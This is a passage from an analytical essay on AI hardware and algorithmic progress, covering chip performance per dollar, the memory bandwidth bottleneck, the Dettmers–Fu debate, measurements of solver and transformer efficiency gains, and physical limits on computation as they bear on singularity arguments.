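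Performance per dollar can still rise if designers get more arithmetic out of each transistor. The H100 has about five times as many transistors as the P100, but its peak rate of 16-bit operations is about 47 times as high.

Energy per operation is also still falling. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by roughly 40 per cent a year, but it also says that efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years, which is about 29 per cent a year. In its example, the B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of about 32 per cent a year. All these chips still use far more energy than Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit. Computation per watt and computation per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much electricity as before, and total consumption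 rises with spending.

### Memory

AI chips store a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Memory speed has improved much more slowly than arithmetic speed. According to *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, peak compute grew about 60,000-fold over two decades, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, grew about 100-fold. A hundredfold gain in twenty years is a doubling every three years, which is not stagnation. But arithmetic speed doubled about every fifteen months, so the processor spends a growing share of its time waiting for data.

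The problem is worst when a model writes an answer. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read every weight in use. Consider a model with 30 billion weights of two bytes each on an H100, which reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second:

- Reading the weights takes 60 billion bytes ÷ 3.35 trillion bytes per second ≈ 18 milliseconds.
- The arithmetic, at two operations per weight, takes about 0.06 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed.

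The chip can therefore produce at most about 56 tokens a second for one user, and its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving about 300 users together would keep those units busy, because the chip could read each weight once for all of them. But each conversation also needs its own data in memory, so memory capacity limits how many users the chip can serve at once. That capacity has grown too, from 40 gigabytes on the first A100s to 288 on Nvidia's GB300 of 2025.

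Buyers can also get more bandwidth by buying more chips. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the memory shipped with AI chips has grown by 4 to 4.5 times a year, far faster than the bandwidth of any single chip.

### Operations per dollar and total compute

Epoch AI calculated performance per dollar by dividing the combined peak performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by their combined price. It multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long shows no gain. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by about 49 per cent a year after inflation, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. At that rate it doubles every 1.7 years.

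The growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then rose to roughly a doubling each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. Anyone looking at the figures in mid-2024 could reasonably have thought that progress had ended.

| Chip | Launched | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 0.65 | Sale to customers |
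| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1.00 | Sale to customers |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2024 | 1.76 | Sale to customers |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2025 | 2.33 | Sale to customers |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 2024 | 4.38 | Procurement by Amazon |
| Google TPU v6e | 2024 | 5.88 | Procurement by Google |

These are Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, except the A100's, which is for late 2023. Google's and Amazon's chips look so good partly because the companies use their own designs and so don't pay Nvidia's profit margin. The GB300's figure is also slightly inflated, because the chip handles 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones, so adjusting for length doesn't fully remove the benefit of low precision. From the A100 to the GB200, the gain is 2.7 times in about four and a half years, or a doubling every three years. That is slower than the 49 per cent trend, which also rises when buyers replace old models or turn to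 cheaper in-house chips.

Holding the length of numbers fixed also removes the effect of shorter numbers. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, found that 16-bit performance rose by 36 per cent a year and that 32-bit performance followed a similar trend. These figures measure speed per chip and don't account for price. Like the figures per dollar, they rely on peak speeds, and a chip falls well short of its peak when it is waiting for memory.

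Total installed compute has grown faster than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. By early 2026 it had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, and those chips would draw more than 10 gigawatts of power. The largest known data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about a tenth of that capacity.

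Most of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute each year. If chips stopped improving but spending kept growing at the same rate, training compute would still grow 3.5-fold a year. Spending can't grow that fast for long, though, because a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $150 billion after four years.

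### Dettmers's case that GPUs have peaked

Dettmers thinks hardware progress is close to its end. His first reason is that smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data across a chip. He illustrates this with a processor's caches, which are small stores of recently used data. The larger caches use the same technology as the smallest but are slower because they are further from the core. On a flat chip, quadrupling the memory about doubles its length and width.

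Dettmers says that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay in a bare wire, whose resistance and capacitance both grow with its length. Engineers put amplifiers along long wires, which makes the delay grow roughly in proportion to length but uses extra power. Horowitz's figures support the general point that moving data farther takes more energy. Reading 64 bits took about 10 picojoules from a small cache, 100 from a large one and at least 1,300 from main memory, compared with about 4 for a multiplication. According to Dettmers, memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area, and a designer could easily build a chip with ten exaflops (10¹⁹ operations a second) but couldn't supply it with data.

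He thinks that since their 2018 peak in performance per dollar, graphics processors have relied on one-off features: 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory, a unit that moves blocks of data in the background, and then 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. His own research identified the short number formats that preserve the most accuracy for the memory they use, and chipmakers have adopted the results. He says designers can now only trade memory against speed.

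Companies can still gain some performance by improving how they connect chips within a rack, the cabinet that holds them. A transformer stores the keys and values of earlier words to avoid recomputing them for each new one, and moving this data efficiently between chips is one of the main problems in running large models. But he thinks there is essentially one best way to design such a system, and that the gains will run out in 2026 or 2027. After that he expects only better memory and cheaper packaging. He also doubts that a superintelligence would help much, because developing, manufacturing and testing memory would still take time.

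He argues that linear progress needs exponential resources, because physical resources interfere with one another as more are concentrated in one place, and new ideas overlap with those a field already has. He cites particle physics, where increasingly expensive experiments mostly rule out theories. In AI, he says, exponential improvements in GPUs used to offset the exponentially growing needs of larger models, so linear improvement came at a roughly linear cost to developers. Now that GPUs have stopped improving, he argues, that cost grows exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling had one year left, or perhaps two.

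The price data contradict the claim that hardware performance for the money peaked in 2018. The GB200 gives 2.7 times as much performance for the money as a chip launched in 2020, even after removing most of the gain from shorter number formats. If tensor cores and better memory count as one-off features, as Dettmers could argue, then so does nearly every advance in the history of processors, including the cache. One-off improvements can keep a trend going for decades if engineers keep finding new ones. They probably won't keep finding them in number formats, and Epoch AI agrees that developers had captured most of the easy gains there by 2025.

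His account of costs also doesn't match the historical record. Training costs were already growing exponentially while GPUs were improving, because better chips accounted for only a small part of the growth in compute. A halt in chip progress would therefore be less of a turning point than he suggests, and developers could run out of money even if chips keep improving on schedule.

### Fu's reply

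Fu answers that developers are far from fully using the chips they already have. He puts utilisation at about 20 per cent in training runs such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4. According to Together AI's December 2025 summary of his view, current models are also a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on older hardware and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to show their effect. Epoch AI found such a lag, with a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it.

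Fu is an assistant professor at the University of California, San Diego, and also vice-president of kernels at Together AI, which sells AI computing. A kernel is a small program that runs one of the central calculations on a chip, and better kernels get more computing out of the company's hardware. So he knows a great deal about wasted capacity and has a commercial reason to be optimistic about recovering it. Dettmers became known for compressing models by storing their numbers in fewer bits, but he left that field in August 2024, partly because he thought it had reached diminishing returns.

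The 20 per cent utilisation figure leaves less room for improvement than it seems to. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the theoretical peak used to calculate the percentage. Meta reached about 40 per cent with 16-bit arithmetic when it trained Llama 3 in 2024, so a doubling looks realistic but a fivefold gain does not. The utilisation of less than 10 per cent when models answer users may even support Dettmers, because utilisation is low when arithmetic units are waiting for data. Software can reduce some of this waiting by serving more users together, but some of it can only be reduced with faster memory.

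The two also disagree about 4-bit numbers. Fu counts training with them as a gain still to come, while Dettmers puts them at the end of his list. Both can be right, because chips already have 4-bit circuits but most developers haven't yet learned to train with them. Turck (2026) interviewed the two together in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, and they agreed on more than the titles of their essays suggest. Fu said that AI agents could already help write GPU kernels, and Dettmers urged people to use agents or be left behind. If agents get good at writing kernels, AI would improve the performance of its own hardware without any change to the chips.

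### The evidence from 2026

Hardware is still improving a year after Dettmers's essay. Nvidia has started shipping its next generation, Rubin, though Epoch AI notes that the company had recorded no sales of it by the end of July. Wing VC credits Rubin with 11 times the memory bandwidth of the A100, which would be nearly three times that of Blackwell. Better memory was one of the few improvements Dettmers still expected. Wing VC also credits Rubin with at least 56 times the A100's low-precision arithmetic performance, so the gap he worries about, between arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, has kept widening too.

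The computing capacity the industry adds each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations. Broadcom, which supplies Google's tensor processors, doubled the compute it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s.

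The rack-level gains that Dettmers expected to run out had not done so by late 2026, but his deadline extends to 2027, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. Jason Li has built an index that covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that, by this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute grew 2.6-fold. Whole systems have therefore been improving faster than the arithmetic speed of their chips suggests.

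His case looks stronger for memory, though the immediate problem is a shortage of factories. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory, and they also supply the makers of phones, cars and games consoles. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, describes a December forecast by the market researcher IDC. Supply agreements and orders for AI now take up about half of the available capacity for the two main types of memory chip. IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and another 16.5 per cent in 2027. It also expects phone shipments to fall below a billion in 2027, for the first time since 2012. New factories will probably serve AI and servers first, and IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028.

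Higher memory prices have made cheap laptops worse value this winter, and they may also affect AI developers, because memory is the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar end in 2025, so they can't show how much of the recent gain these prices have cancelled. The shortage differs from a technical limit because the chips still work as well as they did and more factories would bring the price down. Dettmers's argument about distance would hold however many factories there were.

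### If hardware really stopped

A real halt in hardware progress would not support premise 1, which already assumes that scale grew in the past. An end to that growth would change the outlook for the next few decades, but it would not be evidence about whether the web or the transformer was a real novelty.

The end of Dennard scaling suggests that a halt might even make the premise less true. Much of the variety in today's hardware exists because clock speeds stopped rising. Chip designers turned instead to multiple cores, graphics processors and tensor cores, and programmers had to learn to write for them. If clocks had reached 1,800 GHz, most people would have had little reason to make these changes.

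A halt in chip design would not immediately stop the growth of compute, because factories could keep making the best existing chips and the old ones would keep running. Each doubling of compute would then require twice as much money and electricity, a burden that would take a few years to become prohibitive. The price of a given level of AI performance has also been falling much faster than chips have been improving.

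Cheaper chips alone would not produce a sudden take-off. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys has doubled about every two and a half years over the long run. At that rate, a thousandfold gain takes 25 years. Whether or not chips keep improving, an intelligence explosion in the next few years would have to get most of its compute from higher spending, or rely on better software that needs less of it.

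## How much progress comes from better algorithms

Halving the number of operations a program needs speeds it up as much as running it on a chip that is twice as fast. Premise 3, that software has not supplied the change a singularity needs and will not, is partly a claim about how much programmers have reduced the operations their programs need. Researchers have measured these reductions for several kinds of program and found everything from no improvement to improvements by factors of many thousands.

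### Allen, Greaves and Kurzweil

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *Technology Review* that the singularity was not near. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they held that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that running existing programs faster would not be enough. They saw three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create something equivalent from scratch. They thought science would have to speed up massively to understand the brain by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity.

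Kurzweil (2011) replied within days in *Kurzweil responds*. He complained that Allen, who had adapted the title of Kurzweil's 2005 book, appeared not to have read it and cited only the 2001 essay. As evidence that software improves, he cited *Designing a Digital Future*, a report that President Obama's science advisers (PCAST) had published the previous December. It describes a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of about 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. Over those fifteen years, hardware speed doubled every 18 months and the efficiency of the algorithms doubled every 12.

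The figure became popular with programmers, and brianpeiris posted the passage as *Algorithms Rule Performance*. But it describes one problem, from a field where progress is unusually easy to measure. Edward Lazowska, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought that algorithms had made the gains from Moore's law "look trivial". Yet the Computing Community Consortium's *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law* (2011) also quotes him as saying that progress is harder to measure on non-numerical tasks. Allen and Greaves could have accepted every number in Kurzweil's example and still replied that planning a factory's output is very different from thinking. The example does weaken a broader claim, close to Lanier's, that software has failed to improve while hardware has improved rapidly.

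### Old programs on new computers

Programs and computers improve together, so a researcher who wants to separate their effects has to run an old and a new program on both an old and a new computer. If the new program on the old computer beats the old program on the new computer, better software improved performance more than better hardware did.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did this for the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for true or false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. They chose three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and compared a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999 with a server from 2019. Each solver had fifteen minutes for each of 200 formulas.

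| Average number of formulas solved, out of 200 | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996 to 2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016 to 2019 | 94 | 191 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas, while the old solvers on the new computer solved 80. When each team could use its best solver for each formula, both solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

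The table also shows why nobody can cleanly divide the credit between hardware and software. The new solvers solved 41 more formulas than the old ones on the old computer, and 111 more on the new one. Some of that difference may come from the choice of formulas, since the count can jump when many formulas become solvable at once. But some probably comes from software that needs modern hardware. MapleSat, which won the 2019 SAT competition, solved 195 formulas on the new computer and only 77 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues suspect that its programmers had tuned it for recent machines. By contrast, Grasp, a solver from 1996, solved 73 formulas on the old computer and only three more on the new one.

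The result also depends on the choice of old solvers. All three already used clause learning, the great advance of the late 1990s. When such a solver's guesses lead to a contradiction, it identifies the combination responsible and adds a rule forbidding it, so it never tries that combination again. Satz, a 1998 solver without clause learning, solved only nine formulas on the 2019 computer, so software would have won easily if the old team had used solvers like it.

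### Optimisation since 2001

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, revisited the kind of example Kurzweil used. In linear programming, a solver looks for the best plan when all the relationships are proportional. A bakery might use it to find the most profitable mix of loaves given its flour and oven hours. Mixed-integer programming also requires some of the answers to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries to send out, which makes the problem much harder.

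Koch and colleagues measured the hardware alone by timing a piece of solver code that had hardly changed in twenty years. On 16 problems, the average time fell from 1,146 seconds on an 870 MHz Pentium III to 56 seconds on a desktop processor of about 2019. This 20-fold speedup halved when the new computer was busy with other work. They then ran the best solvers of about 2001 and of 2020 on the same new computer. The new solvers were about 9 times as fast at linear programming and 50 times as fast at mixed-integer programming. Hardware and software together made linear programming about 180 times faster and mixed-integer programming about 1,000 times faster.

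A ninefold gain in twenty years is a doubling about every six years, much slower than the yearly doubling in Kurzweil's example. His problem was an extreme case, but earlier studies of many linear programs had still found that algorithms became about a thousand times faster between 1987 and 2001. Koch and colleagues say that there has been little theoretical progress on linear programming since. Someone who objected in 2011 that Kurzweil's trend would soon end would have been right about linear programming.

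Mixed-integer solvers did better, improving by 22 per cent a year against about 16 per cent for the hardware. Other estimates are far higher. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reproduces a chart in which solvers became 3.5 million times faster between 1990 and 2019, excluding hardware gains. Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solver speed doubled every 13 months over 21 years, but notes that the head of Gurobi, which sells such a solver, designed the benchmark and did the analysis.

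Much of the disagreement comes from problems that the old solvers do not finish within the time limit. In a standard collection of 240 problems, there were 149 that no old solver could solve in a day on a modern computer, while the new solvers took 104 seconds on average. The average speed-up therefore depends on what time a researcher enters for the failures. It is 37 with a limit of one hour and failures counted as one hour, and 335 with a limit of 24 hours and failures counted as 24 hours. If each failure counts as a hundred times the 24-hour limit, it is 8,125. Koch and colleagues therefore report two separate results, the factor of 50 on problems that both generations of solver can handle and the 149 problems that only the new ones can.

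Those 149 problems matter more to premise 3 than the factor of 50, because a faster computer would have done little for them. A mixed-integer solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number condition. If the answer calls for two and a half lorries, the solver splits the problem into a branch with at most two and a branch with at least three, and keeps splitting until it can prove it has found the best plan. Better methods reduce the number of branches it has to explore. On one problem, the old solver on the old computer explored 28,354 branching points and took 32 hours, while the new solver on the new computer explored one and took under three seconds. Hardware accounts for a factor of about 20 in that speedup of nearly 44,000. On another problem, one new solver's speedup was no greater than the ratio of the two computers' clock speeds.

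The largest jump on the chart in *The Mathematics of László Lovász*, an almost tenfold speedup from one version to the next, came when programmers added cutting planes. These are extra conditions that exclude some fractional answers but no whole-number ones. The chart labels this jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog", and Ralph Gomory had published the best-known cutting planes in the 1950s, decades before they sped up commercial software. Alan Kay would presumably not count them as an invention since 1980, so a large speedup doesn't require his kind of novelty.

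A backlog can run out. Koch and colleagues found that each new idea helps a smaller share of problems, and five problems from a 2003 collection were still unsolved. They also wrote that hardware and algorithms don't fit together as well as they used to. New processors offer more cores, which help a solver explore many branches at once, but the best algorithms leave few branches to explore. No leading solver used graphics processors in 2020, though *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* (Huang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lists graphics processors and AI methods among the field's recent advances.

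### Families of algorithms that never improved

SAT and optimisation attract a lot of research because companies pay for the results. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) gives a less selective picture. It draws on 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, and covers 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the methods for one problem, such as sorting a list. It counts a new method as an improvement if the worst-case number of steps grows more slowly with the size of the problem than it did with earlier methods.

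About half of the families had improved little or not at all. At the other extreme, 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, usually because somebody found a way around an exponential explosion of possibilities. The size of the problem makes a large difference to the comparison with hardware:

| Items in the problem | Improvement of the median family, per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
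|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% |
| One million | 15% | 30% |
| One billion | 28% | 43% |

The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the problem. To find the nearest neighbour of a point, the simplest method checks all *n* points, while a better one takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of *n*. The better method is about 15 times as fast with a hundred points and about four million times as fast with a hundred million. People with small and large problems could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the same invention mattered.

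The families that barely improved did so for different reasons. Some have received little attention, some may be intractable, and others had already reached a ceiling. Sorting a million items by comparing them in pairs takes at least about 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case, and merge sort, a method from the 1940s, needs about 20 million. That leaves almost no room for improvement, which reflects early success more than neglect. Sherry and Thompson also found that progress had slowed. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known, a rate that later decades did not match.

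The survey's standard misses some real progress because it covers only the worst case. Clause learning transformed SAT solving, but it would hardly count by this standard, because solvers that use it still need exponential time on the worst formulas. The survey also leaves out methods that give approximate answers, as neural networks almost always do.

### Measuring progress in AI

Nobody can prove how many steps a computer needs to hold a conversation, so AI researchers instead measure progress by how much compute it takes to train a model to a given level of performance. Suppose an old method takes 10²⁰ operations and a new one takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4, because the old one needs four times as much compute to match it. If a developer switches to the new method and also uses ten times as much compute, its effective compute, which is compute multiplied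 by the efficiency of the algorithms, grows 40-fold.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated this gain from the results of about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured performance by loss, a number that is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text. Their starting point was a known formula for the loss *L* of a model with *N* weights trained on *D* words or parts of words:

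*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the loss no model can eliminate, because text is never fully predictable, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that each year of better methods had the same effect as raising *N* and *D* by fixed percentages, then fitted those percentages to the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is about three times as fast as Moore's law.

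Extending that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Later writers often date the figure from 2012, when the data begin. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and warned that their data contain no direct example of even a 10,000-fold gain. They also could not separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text. Compute grew faster, by about a million-fold over the same period, so they estimated that it accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance.

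### Two changes that depend on scale

A 22,000-fold gain should be traceable to specific inventions by AI researchers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace it with ablation experiments, which remove an improvement from a modern system and measure how much more compute the system then needs. They tested changes to how a network normalises its numbers, marks the position of each word and adjusts its weights, among others. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

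Multiplied together, the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain over a network from before the transformer, but the actual gain was 7.9-fold, presumably because some of the improvements solve the same problems. Including other researchers' estimates for better training text, better ways of cutting text into tokens, and networks that use only part of themselves for each token brings the total to about 76-fold. This leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

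Those experiments used small networks, and Gundlach and colleagues propose as an explanation that the most valuable inventions do little at a small scale. To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps in its running summary, and it was the standard design for language before the transformer. The loss of both fell steadily with more compute, but it fell faster for transformers. The part of the loss that training can remove was proportional to *C*^−0.093 for transformers and *C*^−0.067 for LSTMs, where *C* is compute.

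The small difference between the exponents matters more as compute grows. If a transformer gets ten times as much compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times as much, to improve by the same proportion. The transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold at a poor level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the later refinements from the transformer, its exponent barely changed, so those refinements give about the same gain at any size.

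They identified one other change whose value depends on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any additional compute to make models larger. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that the amount of training text should grow in the same proportion as the model. Following the older advice did little harm to small models but wasted more and more compute as models grew.

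Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to about 10²² operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. Because successive gains multiply, they compared the logarithms of the gains, so that each of two successive tenfold gains counts as half of the combined hundredfold gain.

| Change | Gain at the scale of 2023 | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
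| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. That gain is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and better data or many small inventions might explain the difference.

The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. All the networks had fewer than 30 million weights, and the curves have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023. Varying the difference between the two exponents by 25 per cent either way gives totals from 485 to 35,860. That range includes the estimate by Ho and colleagues, so the reconstruction does not refute it. The comparison may also unfairly favour transformers, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale them and very little time learning how to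 scale LSTMs. The finding that a few changes produced most of the gain is more reliable and held when Gundlach and colleagues varied the exponents.

If the curves hold at 10²⁶ operations, a recurrent network trained at that scale would fall further behind the transformer.

### Progress compared with what

If the value of an invention grows with scale, the speed of algorithmic progress depends on which algorithm researchers use as the reference. Suppose developers stop inventing things in 2023 and train the same transformer with ten times as much compute in each new model. If the first model is 10 times as efficient as an LSTM, the second is 24 times as efficient and the third about 58 times. A researcher would correctly measure rapid exponential progress in algorithms relative to the LSTM, but none relative to the 2023 transformer.

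Gundlach and colleagues give a realistic version of this example. They take a series of modern transformers that use only part of the network for each token and grow at the historical rate. Measured against LSTMs, the series becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year. But it is always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which use the whole network for every token, so its rate of improvement against them is zero. Part of the past decade's rate of software progress may therefore come from growth in compute, and a forecaster cannot assume that software would keep improving at that rate without it.

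This gives the sceptic a better argument than the claim that software has stagnated. For a researcher working with 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of new algorithms might have brought about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain Moore's law would bring in the same time. If compute stopped growing, because chips stopped improving or money ran out, developers would also lose the extra efficiency from larger training runs. Dettmers's idea that a small company could win with better methods looks weaker too, since the best methods of the past decade have worked best for whoever had the most hardware.

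But the same numbers show that better hardware doesn't explain all the progress. A developer using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times more compute to match a transformer. AI chips have recently doubled in performance per dollar every 1.7 years, and at that rate a 352-fold improvement would take about 14 years. The transformer provided that gain through one change of design, which eight people described in a single paper. As a statement about the past, premise 3 fails unless the sceptic denies that today's AI is a change of the relevant kind.

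The measurements are a much weaker guide to future progress, because progress that comes from a few large inventions is harder to predict than progress that comes from many small ones. Another invention as important as the transformer could arrive next year or in twenty years, and how much research it would take is a separate question. A self-improving machine that tests its ideas on small models to save computing power may also discard the best one if its advantage appears only in large models.

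### The falling price of the same answer

Compute-equivalent gain describes training, but most people notice AI progress through what it costs to use. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Individual tests can differ widely from that average. The cost of scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent, whereas a rate of 13-fold a year would give only about a 47-fold fall in 18 months.

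Earlier estimates vary just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one that token prices fell 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another estimate was 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and 3.2-fold on a harder one.

None of these figures measures algorithms alone, because they also reflect cheaper chips, profit margins that shrink when competitors appear, and software that serves more users on the same machine. Dividing 13 by 1.49, the yearly gain in AI chips' performance per dollar, leaves a factor of nearly 9 for everything else, though the two figures cover somewhat different years. Software must account for a good part of that factor, because a company would have to start with enormous margins to cut its prices ninefold every year by giving up profit alone.

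Some of the software gain again depends on scale. Developers often train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large, expensive one, which lets the small model reach a given score at a lower cost than it could by itself. The customer pays a low price per question, while the cost of the large model is counted elsewhere. Prices for a fixed score could therefore fall quickly even in a year when the best models hardly improved. Falling prices still matter to the argument about a singularity, because a machine that designs its successors has to be run as well as trained. If each copy costs a thirteenth as much to run after a year, the same budget pays for thirteen times as many copies.

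### An old problem and a new author

Allen and Greaves assumed that people would have to write the missing software, which has started to look doubtful. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for the minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point of a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. The algorithm makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible links, a combination computer scientists had sought for decades. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the three wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify these ideas.

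This will make little practical difference to the electricity company, because in 2000 Bernard Chazelle had already found a method whose running time grows in proportion to the size of the network, multiplied by a factor that stays at 4 or less for any network that could exist. A randomised method from the 1990s already ran in proportional time on average. By Sherry and Thompson's measure, the minimum spanning tree problem would be among the algorithm families with almost nothing left to gain.

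The result matters much more as evidence about who can improve algorithms. Specialists had tried to close this gap for a quarter of a century, and an AI model supplied the ideas that closed it. A year and a half earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and test programs, had found faster ways to multiply small matrices. The prediction in premise 3 now has to cover software written by machines as well as by people. A sceptic can still say that a spanning tree algorithm is easy to confirm, since a few experts can check the proof at a desk. A machine might need a very large training run to confirm that a new neural network design beats the transformer.

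## Physical limits on computation and the distance left to them

Toby Walsh and Roman Yampolskiy agree that physics limits what computers can do. Walsh cites the "many fundamental limits within the universe" as a reason to doubt a singularity, and Yampolskiy lists limits on speed, communication and energy in his reply, *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017). But premise 4, that limits would stall self-improving machines after a few generations, requires the limits to be close. Some are so remote that no engineer will ever reach them, while others are fairly near but apply only to today's kind of chip.

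### The cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat for each bit it erases. The minimum is *kT* ln 2, where *T* is the temperature in kelvins, *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough to erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

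The physicist Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* explains why erasing information requires energy. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never turn two different states of the world into the same state. Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states of the memory become one. The difference between them must be preserved somewhere, and if it does not go into another part of the memory, it goes into the random motion of molecules, which is heat. Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) gives addition as an example. A computer that replaces 2 + 2 with 4 loses information, because 4 could also have come from 1 + 3. The operation NOT, which swaps 0 and 1, loses no information and has no minimum energy requirement.

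Experimenters confirmed Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, in 2012, according to Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014). Refrigeration does not lower the total energy required. The minimum is 75 times smaller at 4 kelvins than in a warm room, but even an ideal refrigerator in that room needs 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, so the total is unchanged.

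### Speed, storage, distance and heat

Landauer's limit applies to the energy needed to erase information. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin found a limit on how fast a computer can run. A physical system with average energy *E* needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a distinguishably different state, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. It can therefore perform at most 2*E*/π*ħ* operations a second, or about 6 × 10³³ for each joule. The machine must contain this energy but need not use it up. Dividing the same energy among more processors does not raise the total rate, because each processor then runs more slowly.

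Jacob Bekenstein found that a sphere of radius *R* containing energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant and *c* is the speed of light. Only a black hole reaches this bound.

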